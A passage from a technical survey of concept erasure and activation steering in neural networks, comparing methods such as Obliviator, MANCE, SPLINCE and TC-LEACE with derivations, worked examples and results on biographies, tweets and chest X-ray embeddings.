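where K holds the kernel's value for every pair of activations, L does the same for the labels, and H subtracts averages. Unlike kernel erasure, these methods edit the activation itself, and they require that no kernel coordinate of the result covary with the label.

### Obliviator's gradual reshaping

Obliviator works in rounds of two steps. In the first, it trains a neural network, the encoder, to produce an f(x) that minimizes

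HSIC(f(x), z) − τ₁ HSIC(f(x), x) − τ₂ HSIC(f(x), x′) − τ₃ HSIC(f(x), y).

Here x is the original activation, x′ is the activation at the start of this round, and the τs are weights. The last term requires task labels, so the unsupervised version omits it.

The encoder responds only to this total, so it tends to lose weak dependencies, even ones that matter for the task. The second step counteracts this by solving an eigenvalue problem to find the functions of f(x) that covary most with x, x′ and y while having zero covariance with z. The values of these functions become the input to the next round, where a new encoder can preserve the useful information more easily.

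Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on the biographies and on two sets of tweets. In the tweets, the concept was the writer's race, inferred from dialect, and the task was to predict either sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. They used several nonlinear classifiers to try to recover the concept from the erased vectors and recorded the highest accuracy. On all three data sets, Obliviator brought this accuracy close to that of always guessing the most common class. With unmodified BERT vectors and no task labels, the best earlier method left accuracy 8 to 12 points above that level.

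In later tests by Simai and colleagues, when Obliviator reduced gender accuracy to about 56%, profession accuracy also fell, from 80.5% with the original vectors to about 56% when Obliviator ran without task labels and 61% when it used them. LEACE had lowered profession accuracy by only about two points on the same kind of data, but it left the nonlinear information in place.

Akbari and colleagues attribute much of the lost task accuracy to how each model represents the two concepts. With task labels and with vectors from a larger model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B, complete erasure reduced profession accuracy only mildly, even though the link between gender and profession in the biographies was the same. Skewed data also increased the loss. In one experiment, they made 80% of the happy tweets come from one dialect group and 80% of the sad tweets from the other. A skewed sample gives a biased estimate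 of the true dependence between the concepts, so an eraser fitted to it removes more of the task information.

Another drawback of Obliviator, as Avitan and colleagues note, is that its output can have a different number of coordinates from the original activation. When the sizes differ, the model's next layer cannot take the output as input, which prevents combining Obliviator with other edits inside a running model.

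### Edits that stay near the data

MANCE (manifold-aware concept erasure) returns vectors of the original size. It is based on the idea that natural activations lie near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Avitan and colleagues hypothesize that moving activations along this surface will damage other concepts less than moving them off it, when both edits remove the same amount of the target concept.

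MANCE first trains a small neural network to predict the concept. The network's gradient at an activation gives the direction in which its prediction changes fastest. MANCE then finds the activation's nearest neighbours among the unedited activations and computes the directions in which they vary most, which approximate the surface at that point. It projects the gradient onto these directions, giving more weight to those with more variation, and rescales the result to a unit vector u. The edit is

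x → x − λ(x·u)u,

with λ small enough that the activation moves only a set fraction of the average distance to its neighbours. MANCE repeats this many times, training a new network every eight rounds because a new network may find traces that the last one missed.

The full version, MANCE++, applies LEACE first, then a projection called CovMatch that removes the largest differences in covariance, and finally uses the neural network to remove what remains. Avitan and colleagues tested it on 39 combinations of model and concept. They erased sycophancy, gender or safety and measured the damage to a control concept, which was respectively the answer a model prefers, a person's profession or the helpfulness of a response. The table shows the results when methods could lower accuracy on the control concept by at most three points. Leakage is the attacker's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing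 the majority class, averaged over the cases within this limit.

| Method | Leakage (points) | Cases within the limit | Cases at chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 | 39 | 5 |
| LEACE and CovMatch | 8.9 | 38 | 16 |
| Obliviator | 4.0 | 39 | 13 |
| MANCE alone | 2.0 | 39 | 20 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 37 | 32 |
| MANCE++ without the manifold | 9.8 | 30 | 11 |

Linear methods were enough for sycophancy. Gender was harder to erase because it is correlated with profession. With a limit of five points, MANCE++ reduced gender to chance in 12 of the 13 models, while Obliviator did so in none. With a limit of one point, MANCE++ succeeded in only 3. The pattern was similar for 40 facial attributes in image embeddings, where the controls for erasing "male" included wearing lipstick.

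The last row of the table is the main evidence for the manifold hypothesis, but unlike MANCE++, that version follows the full gradient and uses one step size for every activation instead of capping each step by the distance to the neighbours. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the cap on step size. The figures for Obliviator are uncertain too, because another table in *MANCE* counts it as within the limit in only 13 cases, all of them at chance.

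The attack was also fairly weak. It used a two-layer network with 128 hidden units, trained for at most 200 steps on 7,200 examples. For each iterative method, Avitan and colleagues picked the best round using the test data, which makes these methods look better than they would in practice.

### How much perfect erasure can preserve

Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, asked how much information an edit can preserve if it removes a concept completely. The entropy H(x) is the number of bits needed on average to specify an activation, and the mutual information I(f(x); x) is the number of bits that the edited activation still provides about the original. Perfect erasure means that I(f(x); z) = 0. They assume that there are finitely many possible activations, as with a fixed vocabulary of word vectors, and that each belongs to only one class.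 Then

I(f(x); x) ≤ H(x | z).

The right-hand side is the entropy that remains once we know the label. An edited activation with no information about the class can only be used to identify which member of its class the original was. Because each activation belongs to a single class, H(x | z) equals H(x) − H(z), so erasing a yes/no concept at this limit loses at most one bit.

Their example has four equally likely activations, with x₁ and x₂ in one class and x₃ and x₄ in the other. An edit can send x₁ and x₃ to one output and x₂ and x₄ to another. The output then provides no information about the class and one bit about the activation, the most the bound allows.

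The edit works because the two classes have the same list of probabilities. Chowdhury and colleagues hypothesize that this condition is essential, and write that the bound can't be reached without it. The condition is necessary if every activation has one fixed output, but an edit that chooses outputs at random can reach the bound without it. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each have probability ½ within their class, while x₃ and x₄ have probabilities ¾ and ¼ within theirs. The edit sends x₁ to output a, and x₂ to b or c with equal probability. It sends x₃ to a two thirds of the time and to b otherwise, and it sends x₄ to c. Both classes now produce a, b and c with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼, so the output does not reveal the class. Anyone who knows both the class and the output can still work out the original activation, which is Chowdhury and colleagues' condition for reaching the bound.

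On synthetic data, their own method erased the concept perfectly, but it reached the bound only when the classes had matching probabilities. They also erased gender from GloVe embeddings and religion from OpenAI embeddings of online comments. On these embeddings, the method left less information about the concept than LEACE, INLP and several nonlinear methods, and preserved about as much information about the original vectors as the nonlinear methods did. It has to estimate the probability of each activation from a sample, which is difficult with thousands of coordinates.

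The bound measures information about the activation, and that information may be useless for a task. Suppose the four activations represent a male nurse, a male doctor, a female nurse and a female doctor. Merging the two nurses and merging the two doctors reaches the bound. Merging the male nurse with the female doctor and the male doctor with the female nurse also reaches it, but then no classifier can predict profession.

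### The conditional autoencoder

Simai and colleagues designed a method that aims at the same limit, H(x | z). An encoder e turns the activation into a code of 512 numbers. A decoder d receives the code together with the true concept label, and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training minimizes the average of

‖x − d(e(x), z)‖² + λ HSIC(e(x), z).

The code is the erased representation. The first term makes it preserve whatever the decoder needs. The decoder already has the concept label, so the code does not need to contain it, and the second term penalizes the code if it does. Training uses no task labels.

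The theory treats each activation as x = g(u, z), where u is everything about the input other than the concept. It assumes that z has discrete values, that no two pairs (u, z) produce the same activation, and that u and z are independent. Suppose also that the decoder reconstructs every activation exactly and that the code is independent of z. Then no classifier of any kind can predict z from the code better than by guessing, and no other code independent of z preserves more information about x. The second part follows from the identity

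I(e(x); x) = H(x | z) − H(x | e(x), z),

which holds for any code independent of z. Exact reconstruction makes the last term zero.

The protection against classifiers restates the condition that the code is independent of z, so the theorem adds only the result about preservation. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that training on a finite sample guarantees neither exact reconstruction nor independence. They also show that preservation degrades gradually, because if u can be recovered stably from x, the squared error in recovering it is at most a constant times the reconstruction error.

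The assumption that u and z are independent is unrealistic for gender and profession, so a simulation tested what happens when it fails. In the simulation, u had three coordinates, and the concept depended on the first with a strength that ranged from none to complete. At every strength, a neural network predicted the concept from the code no better than chance. As the dependence grew, the code lost more information about the first coordinate but almost none about the other two.

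The tests on real models used a stronger attack than the one in *MANCE*. The attacker was a network with five hidden layers, scored by its highest accuracy over three training runs. The table compares accuracy on profession in the biographies at roughly the same gender leakage. Always guessing the majority gender gives 53.7% accuracy on gender. The range for Obliviator covers its versions without and with task labels.

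| Model | Gender accuracy | Profession, autoencoder | Profession, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Much of the damage that Akbari and colleagues measured therefore came from Obliviator itself and is not inevitable in nonlinear erasure. Simai and colleagues attribute it to Obliviator's use of HSIC to preserve information. HSIC is a good test for zero dependence, but a code with a higher HSIC does not always contain more information. For example, shrinking every number in a code towards zero brings its HSIC with x towards zero, although no information is lost.

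They also attacked the codes with a different neural network, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier. On the biographies, these classifiers predicted gender with 54 to 57% accuracy. On the tweets labelled for mentions, they predicted race with 53 to 57% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and mentions with 69 to 71%. On the tweets labelled for sentiment, their accuracy on race was within about a percentage point of always guessing the majority class, and they predicted sentiment with 62 to 67% accuracy.

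A statistical test was more sensitive than the classifiers. It detected no dependence between the codes and race in any of the 20 samples of 1,000 tweets from each data set. With 5,000 tweets per sample, it detected dependence in 13 of 20 samples from the mention data and 10 of 20 from the sentiment data. The codes are therefore nearly independent of race, but the theorem's condition does not hold exactly.

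The decoder can also steer activations. Replacing the true label z with another value z′ gives d(e(x), z′), an activation with the same code but a different concept value. Exact steering requires one more assumption. In the example of nurses and doctors, a code could group male nurses with female doctors, and a decoder given the gender would still reconstruct everyone exactly. But changing the gender would then turn a male nurse into a female doctor. This can happen only if nurses and doctors are equally common, because otherwise the mixed-up code would have different frequencies for men and women, which violates independence. Simai and colleagues therefore assume that u has no symmetry of this kind.

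When the autoencoder's edit changed female to male on BERT, an existing gender classifier predicted male 99.9% of the time, and an existing profession classifier was 78.2% accurate. Mean matching, which shifts the activations to move one class's average onto the other's, did equally well on both measures. But on Llama-2-7B, new classifiers recovered the original gender with 63% accuracy after the autoencoder's edit and 94% after mean matching.

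Using the decoder during text generation was harder. When Simai and colleagues replaced the activation at every token of Qwen2.5-7B with the decoder's output, reconstruction errors ruined the text. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely a model finds a text, rose from 3.4 to 2,807. They instead added only the change that the decoder predicts:

x + β[d(e(x), z′) − d(e(x), z)].

With β = 1, this reduced average toxicity from 0.163 to 0.074 at a perplexity of 3.8. Adding a fixed steering vector reached 0.076 at a perplexity of 4.0, so the advantage was small. The version that works for generation also no longer guarantees erasure, because the formula keeps the part of the original activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, which may contain traces of the concept.

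### Algorithms invented by agents

d_model, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, according to Y Combinator's *d_model* profile, gave the design of erasure algorithms to AI agents. It trained language-model agents on its own data and asked them to invent methods that would beat existing ones under the same experimental constraints. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, d_model reports that the results outperform LEACE against nonlinear probes while keeping the edits just as surgical, meaning that they do no more damage to other information. It concludes that agents can do good research on the internals of models if they have a good quantitative target.

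The summary includes neither the algorithms nor any figures. LEACE is also a weak baseline here, because it was not designed to stop nonlinear probes, and the simple covariance step in MANCE++ already halves the leakage that LEACE leaves. Comparing the agents' algorithms with MANCE++ or the conditional autoencoder would better show whether the agents improved on human designs.

A reader's comment below the summary raises the question of whether models use the information these methods remove. The reader had edited ESM-2, a language model for protein sequences, to remove the difference in averages between two structural classes, helices and strands. A further edit aimed at the shape of the classes lowered the probability the model gave to the correct amino acid by 2%. This is one reader's informal result, but it suggests that nonlinear traces of a concept can affect a model's own predictions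 as well as an attacker's probe.

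## Removing one concept while keeping a correlated one

When two concepts tend to occur together in the data, erasing one usually removes part of the other. In the biographies, for example, nurses are more likely to be women, so the direction along which the activations vary with gender also contains information about profession.

The two-dimensional example from the first section has whitened activations with Cov(x, z) = (1, 0) and Cov(x, y) = (0.6, 0.8). LEACE reduces Cov(x, y) to (0, 0.8), which lowers the covariance between y and its fixed readout, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, from 1 to 0.64.

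The loss grows as the angle between the two covariance vectors shrinks. If the cosine of that angle were 0.95 instead of 0.6, the readout would keep less than a tenth of its covariance with y.

### Joint subspace estimation

An early method first finds the directions of both concepts, then deletes only those that belong to z, the unwanted concept. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2023) uses photographs of cows on grass and penguins on snow to show why this is difficult. A classifier trained to recognize grass can use a cow's horns as evidence, so deleting the classifier's direction also deletes information about horns.

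Joint subspace estimation (JSE) trains two logistic classifiers together, one for the background and one for the animal, and requires their weights to be perpendicular. It then projects out the animal direction and trains both again, repeating this until it finds no more animal directions. The remaining background direction is perpendicular to all of them. JSE then looks for further background directions in the same way. It accepts a direction only if that direction predicts the background better than always guessing the more common background, and better than it predicts the animal.

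JSE gives up linear guardedness to preserve information needed for the task. In a simulation, x₁ determined z, x₂ determined y, and the correlation between x₁ and x₂ reached 0.8 or more. JSE is meant to delete x₁ and keep x₂, but because the two are correlated, a linear probe can still partly predict z from x₂.

LEACE achieves guardedness on the same data, but at a correlation of 0.8 it replaces x₂ with x₂ − 0.8x₁. This mixture has no covariance with z in the data used to fit the eraser. But if the correlation disappears in new data, the mixture varies with both features, so a penguin's score depends on whether it is standing on snow. On the simulation's test data, which lacked the correlation, a regression could reconstruct part of the concept's feature from the LEACE activations, and it reconstructed the task's feature less accurately than after JSE.

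On two image datasets in which the concepts were strongly correlated, classifiers trained after JSE did better on uncorrelated test data than those trained after INLP, R-LACE or LEACE. On pairs of sentences encoded by BERT, JSE did about as well as LEACE and R-LACE. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning had made the two concepts overlap in BERT, in which case no pair of perpendicular subspaces would separate them cleanly.

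### Deriving SPLINCE

SPLINCE (Simultaneous Projection for LINear concept removal and Covariance prEservation), from Holstege and colleagues, keeps linear guardedness and adds preservation as a second exact condition. An earlier version of the paper calls the method SPLICE.

Let c = Cov(x, z) and g = Cov(x, y). For a linear edit P, the two conditions are

Pc = 0 and Pg = g.

The cross-covariance with the concept must therefore lie in the kernel of P, and the cross-covariance with the task must lie in its range. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) notes that preserving only the length of g would be a weaker condition. An edit could then rotate g, and an existing classifier would read the task information from the wrong direction.

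Many projections satisfy both conditions, and SPLINCE is the one that changes the activations least. As in the derivation of LEACE, the edit subtracts Qx from x, with Qc = c. Preserving the correlated concept adds the condition Qg = 0, so the amount subtracted from each coordinate must have a fixed covariance with z and none with y.

LEACE used the least-squares prediction of z, which has weights Σ⁻¹c. This prediction usually has some covariance with y, so SPLINCE first subtracts the right multiple of the least-squares prediction of y:

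w = Σ⁻¹(c − λg), with λ = (gᵀΣ⁻¹c) / (gᵀΣ⁻¹g).

The resulting score wᵀx has no covariance with y. Scaling it to remove exactly the covariance with z gives, for activations with mean zero,

f(x) = x − c (wᵀx) / (wᵀc).

If g and c are perpendicular after whitening, λ is zero and the formula reduces to LEACE. SPLINCE and LEACE both subtract along c, but they compute the amount to subtract from different scores.

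In the example, λ = 0.6 and the scaled score is x₁ − 0.75x₂. SPLINCE subtracts this from the first coordinate, so its matrix is

[[0, 0.75], [0, 1]].

This matrix sends (1, 0) to zero and leaves (0.6, 0.8) unchanged. It replaces the first coordinate with three quarters of the second. The activation (2, 1) becomes (0.75, 1), where LEACE would give (0, 1). The fixed readout of y is 2.0 for the original activation, 0.8 after LEACE and 1.25 after SPLINCE. SPLINCE can change the readout of an individual activation, but it keeps the readout's covariance with y across the data set at 1.

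The method extends to labels with many classes, where Cov(x, z) and Cov(x, y) are matrices. In whitened coordinates, the columns of Cov(x, z) span the kernel, and the range contains the columns of Cov(x, y) and every direction perpendicular to both sets of columns. Holstege and colleagues prove that this is the unique solution with the smallest expected squared change.

No solution exists when the two conditions apply to the same nonzero vector, because the edit cannot both delete that vector and leave it unchanged. With one concept label and one task label, this happens when c and g are parallel. With more labels, it happens when some nonzero combination of the concept's covariances equals a combination of the task's.

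### The cost of preserving a similar concept

Covariance vectors estimated from real data are almost never exactly parallel, so the formula will usually return an answer. But the closer they are to parallel, the larger the edit has to be.

The expected squared change in the example is 1 for LEACE and 1 + 0.75² = 1.5625 for SPLINCE. If θ is the angle between the two covariance vectors, SPLINCE replaces the first coordinate with x₂ multiplied by cos θ / sin θ. The expected squared change is then

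1 + cos²θ / sin²θ = 1 / sin²θ.

The same ratio between SPLINCE and LEACE holds for activations that are not whitened, as long as we measure the angle after whitening. The cosine of this angle equals the correlation between the least-squares predictions of z and y, so we can easily compute it before making the edit.

SPLINCE's edit is about 1.6 times as large as LEACE's at a cosine of 0.6, about 10 times as large at 0.95, and about 50 times as large at 0.99. At 0.95, SPLINCE replaces the first coordinate with about three times the second, so the first coordinate's variance rises from 1 to more than 9. Any part of the model trained on the original activations would then receive values well outside their usual range. Estimation errors also matter more, because a small error in either vector can greatly change a narrow angle.

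SPLINCE preserves only the covariance with the labels we give it. It does not protect information about other tasks, and may damage that information more than LEACE would because it makes a larger edit. SPLINCE therefore makes most sense when we know in advance what the activations will be used for.

### When retraining removes the difference

Holstege and colleagues prove that if we fully retrain a linear classifier with no penalty on its weights, it will make the same predictions after any two projections with the same kernel. SPLINCE and LEACE have the same kernel, so the retrained classifier's predictions will be identical after either method.

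For a given kernel, the best remaining score for predicting y is the same whichever range we choose, because a projection only moves an activation along directions in its kernel. The edit removes any score that depends on those directions and leaves the value of every other score unchanged.

In the example, both edits leave only multiples of x₂. LEACE stores x₂ as (0, x₂), and SPLINCE stores it as (0.75x₂, x₂). A classifier can undo this difference by changing its weights, so it can get no more information about y after SPLINCE than after LEACE.

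The range matters again if training penalizes large weights, as is common. To produce the score x₂, a classifier needs weights with a squared length of 1 after LEACE but only 0.64 after SPLINCE, so the penalty does less to discourage it from using task information after SPLINCE. The range also matters for components that aren't retrained. Any advantage SPLINCE has over LEACE for a linear classifier must come from the weight penalty, from a lack of retraining, or from training that stopped early.

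### Experiments with SPLINCE

Holstege and colleagues tested classifiers on the biographies and on a multilingual collection of toxic and harmless text. They also used Winobias, which tests whether a language model correctly identifies whom a pronoun refers to in sentences that match or contradict stereotypes about occupations. On the biographies and Winobias, SPLINCE removed the protected attribute and reduced performance on the main task less than earlier methods did.

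In a test on Llama models, the aim was to erase reliance on gender stereotypes while preserving reliance on factual gender. A model relies on a stereotype if it predicts that a nurse is a woman, and on factual gender if it predicts that a waitress is. In some cases, the model's reliance on factual gender increased, which is a side effect even if the change is in the desired direction.

The two-dimensional example suggests how this could happen. The original readout of y is 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, and after SPLINCE it becomes 1.25x₂. The edit compensates for the loss of x₁ by giving more weight to x₂, so the readout keeps the same covariance with y across the whole data set. But when two inputs have the same value of x₁, a difference in x₂ now changes the readout more than it did before. In the Llama test, this would mean a stronger response to factual gender among words with the same stereotype.

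SPLINCE was less reliable when applied inside the network, and it failed in some tests on middle layers. Its guarantee covers only linear readouts of the edited layer, but later layers are nonlinear. They may depend on information that has no linear relationship with y at the edited layer, and the larger activations that SPLINCE can produce may disrupt them.

*Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) instead changes the model's weights to reduce stereotypes while preserving factual gender. It applies this method to translation as well as English text, since a translator often needs factual gender to choose the right word.

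### Leakage within task classes

Even when SPLINCE works as intended, z may still be predictable among inputs with the same value of y. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that some of this leakage is unavoidable whenever y and z are associated and the edited activations still contain linear information about y.

Suppose 80% of the women in a data set are nurses and 20% of the men are. A score that averages 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else, regardless of gender, will average 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. Linear guardedness requires these two averages to be equal. To meet that requirement and keep a gap of 1 between nurses and others within each gender, men must score 0.6 higher on average than women in the same profession. Anyone who knows a person's profession can then use the score to help predict their gender.

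The general proof splits the covariance between the activations and z into three parts. Let q be the share of inputs with y = 1. Let c₀ and c₁ be the covariances with z among inputs with y = 0 and y = 1, and let ρ₀ and ρ₁ be the shares of those inputs that have the concept. Then

Cov(x, z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + (ρ₁ − ρ₀)Cov(x, y).

The first two terms describe how the activations vary with z within each task class. The third arises because the activations vary with y, which is associated with z. The equation also holds for edited activations, and erasure makes its left-hand side zero. If y and z are associated and the edit preserves some covariance with y, the third term is not zero, so the first two must cancel it. Within at least one class, the edited activations therefore still have a nonzero covariance with z.

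SPLINCE cannot avoid this because it is designed to preserve the covariance with y. The nonlinear methods in the previous section have a similar problem. If an edited activation is independent of z but still contains information about an associated y, it must depend on z within at least one task class.

This conflict may be why refitting the profession classifier after LEACE restored much of the gender gap within professions in the biographies.

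### A test on chest X-rays

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* considers a hospital that shares embeddings of chest X-rays so others can train programs to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The hospital does not want the embeddings to reveal whether a patient had a chest tube, because that would disclose past treatment. The experiment used 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. Pneumothorax was present in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without.

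A person who knows only the diagnosis can therefore guess fairly well which patients had a tube. The experiment measured such guesses with AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random patient with a tube above a random patient without one. Random scores give 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and the diagnosis alone gives 0.886. The hospital has already accepted this disclosure by sharing embeddings that reveal the diagnosis, so the useful measure of leakage is how well an attacker can detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

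LEACE passed two common checks, but the embeddings still held information about the erased concept beyond what the diagnosis reveals. A linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, as the theorem guarantees. On new patients, the best attacker that saw only the embeddings reached 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. However, an attacker that also knew the diagnosis reached 0.771 when ranking patients with the same diagnosis, far better than chance.

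LEACE also reduced the linear pneumothorax classifier's AUROC from 0.907 to 0.731. Almost three quarters of the loss came from comparisons between a patient with a tube and one without. Before the edit, the classifier detected treated cases of pneumothorax more easily than untreated ones, probably because it used the tube as a clue. After the edit, treated cases were much harder to detect, and the classifier gave lower scores to patients with tubes, as the proof implies.

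It is possible to estimate this cost before making the edit. Let β be the difference between 88% and 11%, or 0.77, and let Δ be the number of standard deviations that separate patients with and without pneumothorax when tube status is the same. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread and the separation is the same with and without a tube, LEACE reduces the AUROC for comparing treated patients with people who have neither a tube nor pneumothorax to

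Φ((1 − β)Δ / √2),

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve below t. Among patients without tubes, the original classifier had an AUROC of 0.886, which gives a prediction of about 0.61. The measured value was 0.614. A fuller calculation, which allowed different separations in the two groups, predicted a total loss of 0.146 from comparisons between patients with and without tubes. The actual loss was 0.128, partly because guardedness held only approximately on new patients.

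### Erasing within each task class

The remedy in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* is Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which erases z separately within each task class and leaves the association that comes from y. It computes the covariances c₀ and c₁ and maps both to zero with a single projection. Among all affine edits that remove both, it chooses the one with the smallest expected squared change to the activations. Fitting it requires labels for both z and y, but the fitted edit can be applied to new activations without labels.

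After this edit, the first two terms of the earlier equation are zero, leaving

Cov(f(x), z) = (ρ₁ − ρ₀)Cov(f(x), y).

Like JSE, TC-LEACE does not guarantee linear guardedness for the population as a whole, but it does guarantee it within each task class of the data used to fit it, which JSE does not. The table compares the methods' AUROC on new X-rays, using embeddings from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays.

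| Measure | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting tubes, diagnosis unknown | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Detecting tubes within a diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Detecting tubes within a diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detecting pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

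TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the damage that LEACE did to the linear pneumothorax classifier, with almost the same leakage within each diagnosis. Measuring leakage without accounting for diagnosis would misleadingly show more for TC-LEACE, because the measurement would include the association with the diagnosis that TC-LEACE allows.

TC-LEACE has less advantage over LEACE when the classifier is a neural network, because neural networks detected pneumothorax almost as well after LEACE as before it. Nonlinear classifiers could still detect tubes after either method.

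TC-LEACE also left some linear leakage on new patients. Only 170 images showed a tube without pneumothorax, so the direction to delete within that group was hard to estimate. A further experiment mostly avoided this problem by fitting the erasers on the same embeddings the hospital would release. After LEACE, a linear attacker that knew the diagnosis had an AUROC of 0.564 among patients without pneumothorax and 0.530 among patients with it. After TC-LEACE, the AUROCs were 0.502 and 0.483. This supports the theorem, since LEACE still leaked within each diagnosis even though its overall guarantee held exactly on the released data.

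Newly trained linear classifiers gave almost the same results with SPLINCE as with LEACE, differing by at most 0.009. This agrees with the theorem on retraining, although these classifiers had a penalty on their weights.

Another method made leakage worse. It shifts the embeddings of patients with and without tubes so that the two groups have the same average, much as Oracle LEACE does. For a neural network given the diagnosis, the AUROC for detecting tubes rose from 0.877 without an edit to 0.944. Much of the original difference between the groups came from pneumothorax, which was far more common among patients with tubes. Subtracting the whole difference moved patients with tubes too far from others with the same diagnosis, which made them easier to identify.

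### Weaker associations

The X-rays are a single case with an unusually strong association. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also tested 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities, using four image models. In each pair, one attribute was the task and the other was the concept to erase. For example, the task might be to detect a smile while erasing high cheekbones.

After LEACE, attackers that were given the task label still had an average AUROC of 0.860 to 0.900 for the erased attribute, depending on the model. LEACE left over 90% of the original leakage within task classes, measured as the attackers' advantage over chance. Most of the remaining leakage was nonlinear. Linear attackers without the task label reached an AUROC of only 0.538 to 0.554 on new photographs.

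TC-LEACE helped mainly when the two attributes were strongly associated. In the most strongly associated third of pairs, it removed about two thirds of the task loss that came from comparing people with and without the erased attribute. The benefit was close to zero in the middle third, and in the weakest third TC-LEACE did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it deletes up to two directions instead of one. Across all 85 pairs, the reduction in this task loss was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

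The choice of method depends on what the edit is meant to prevent. If a linear classifier must give men and women the same average score, the edit needs overall guardedness, which LEACE and SPLINCE both provide. If a difference in average scores is acceptable when it comes only from the task, TC-LEACE is more suitable. The first goal resembles demographic parity, a definition of fairness that requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups. The second resembles equalized odds, which requires equal error rates among people with the same true label.

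TC-LEACE does not require Cov(x, y) to stay fixed, so it can still remove some task information. A projection could delete c₀ and c₁, as TC-LEACE does, while keeping Cov(x, y) fixed, as SPLINCE does. This is possible whenever Cov(x, y) is not a linear combination of c₀ and c₁. As with SPLINCE, the edit would become very large if Cov(x, y) were close to such a combination.

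## Adding a concept or replacing it with another

The edits so far remove a concept from the activations, sometimes while preserving another. Steering can add more of a concept, and switching replaces one concept with another. Both require a vector for the concept being added, and we must choose how much of it to use.

### Making and adding a steering vector

Most steering vectors come from contrasting prompts. For cheerfulness, we could give a model the same hundred questions twice, once with an instruction to answer cheerfully and once with an instruction to answer gloomily. We record the activations at one layer and compute the mean-difference vector v between the two sets. The subject matter is the same in both sets and cancels out, so v mostly reflects the change of mood. When the model later writes new text, we add a multiple of v:

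f(x) = x + αv.

With α = 1, the edit moves the average activation without the concept onto the average with it. In the first section's four-point example, v = (3, 1) moves (1, 1) to (4, 2). Many researchers first scale v to length one, and the same move then requires α ≈ 3.16. The value of α therefore means little unless we also know the length of v.

Any other consistent difference between the two sets also ends up in v. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts, with 144 training examples for each. GPT-4o-mini wrote the half that contained the concept, and the model to be steered wrote the other half. So the mean-difference vector for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, probably contains some of the difference in style between the two models.

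The wording of the prompts also affects a steering vector's direction. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) built several vectors from the same examples, changing only the type of prompt. The cosines between pairs of these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, so some were almost perpendicular, yet they steered about equally well. A model may respond to a concept along several directions, much as BERT stores gender redundantly.

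The next choice is the layer. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, made vectors meant to lead Llama-2-13B to repeat one of two grammatical constructions. At layer 10 of 40, the vectors for the two constructions often pushed the model the same way. From layer 15 on, each pushed it towards the intended construction. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, found that the best layers were near the middle, while a poor choice either had no effect or made the model write nonsense. Vectors can also work less well in deeper layers. In AxBench, mean-difference vectors scored about two thirds higher at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers than at layer 20.

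Researchers must also choose which tokens to record activations from and which tokens to add the vector to. Marshall and colleagues record at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer, and edit every token at one layer of the residual stream. Zhou and colleagues add their vector only at the verb, where the model has to choose a construction.

If the steering strength is too low, the text doesn't visibly change, and if it is too high, the text becomes incoherent. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, picked the best using five instructions, and reported its score on five others. Reporting the score used to pick the strength would tend to favor steering over prompting, because the highest of 14 noisy scores tends to be too high and prompting has no strength to tune. With every method, the model followed instructions less well as the strength rose.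 At the earlier layers, the concept first became more prominent in the text and then less so.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides vectors without any contrasting prompts. It is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature i has an encoder vector eᵢ, which measures it, and a decoder vector dᵢ, which contributes to the reconstruction:

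aᵢ = σ(x·eᵢ + bᵢ), and x ≈ Σ aᵢdᵢ + a constant.

The function σ sets low scores to zero. After training, a language model usually labels each feature based on text in which the feature is active.

Feature steering adds a multiple of the feature's decoder vector dᵢ to the activation x, giving x + αdᵢ. Like LEACE, an SAE uses one vector to measure a concept and another to edit it.

Clamping instead sets the feature to a fixed value a* by adding (a* − aᵢ)dᵢ, so an activation that already has the feature strongly changes less than one that lacks it. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) set the feature to a multiple of the largest feature value in the current activation, because the same fixed value can have very different effects in different contexts. They also pass the SAE's reconstruction to the next layer instead of the original activation,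 so their edit includes the reconstruction error.

The SAE finds its features without labelled data, but it may have no feature for the concept we want, or the feature's label may be wrong. Wu and colleagues note that automatic labels often describe particular words and miss broader ideas.

### Removing, reflecting and resetting

Adding αv moves every activation by the same amount, whether or not it already contains the concept. Other edits first measure how much of the concept is there. If u is the mean-difference vector scaled to length one, they have the form

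f(x) = x − β(x·u)u.

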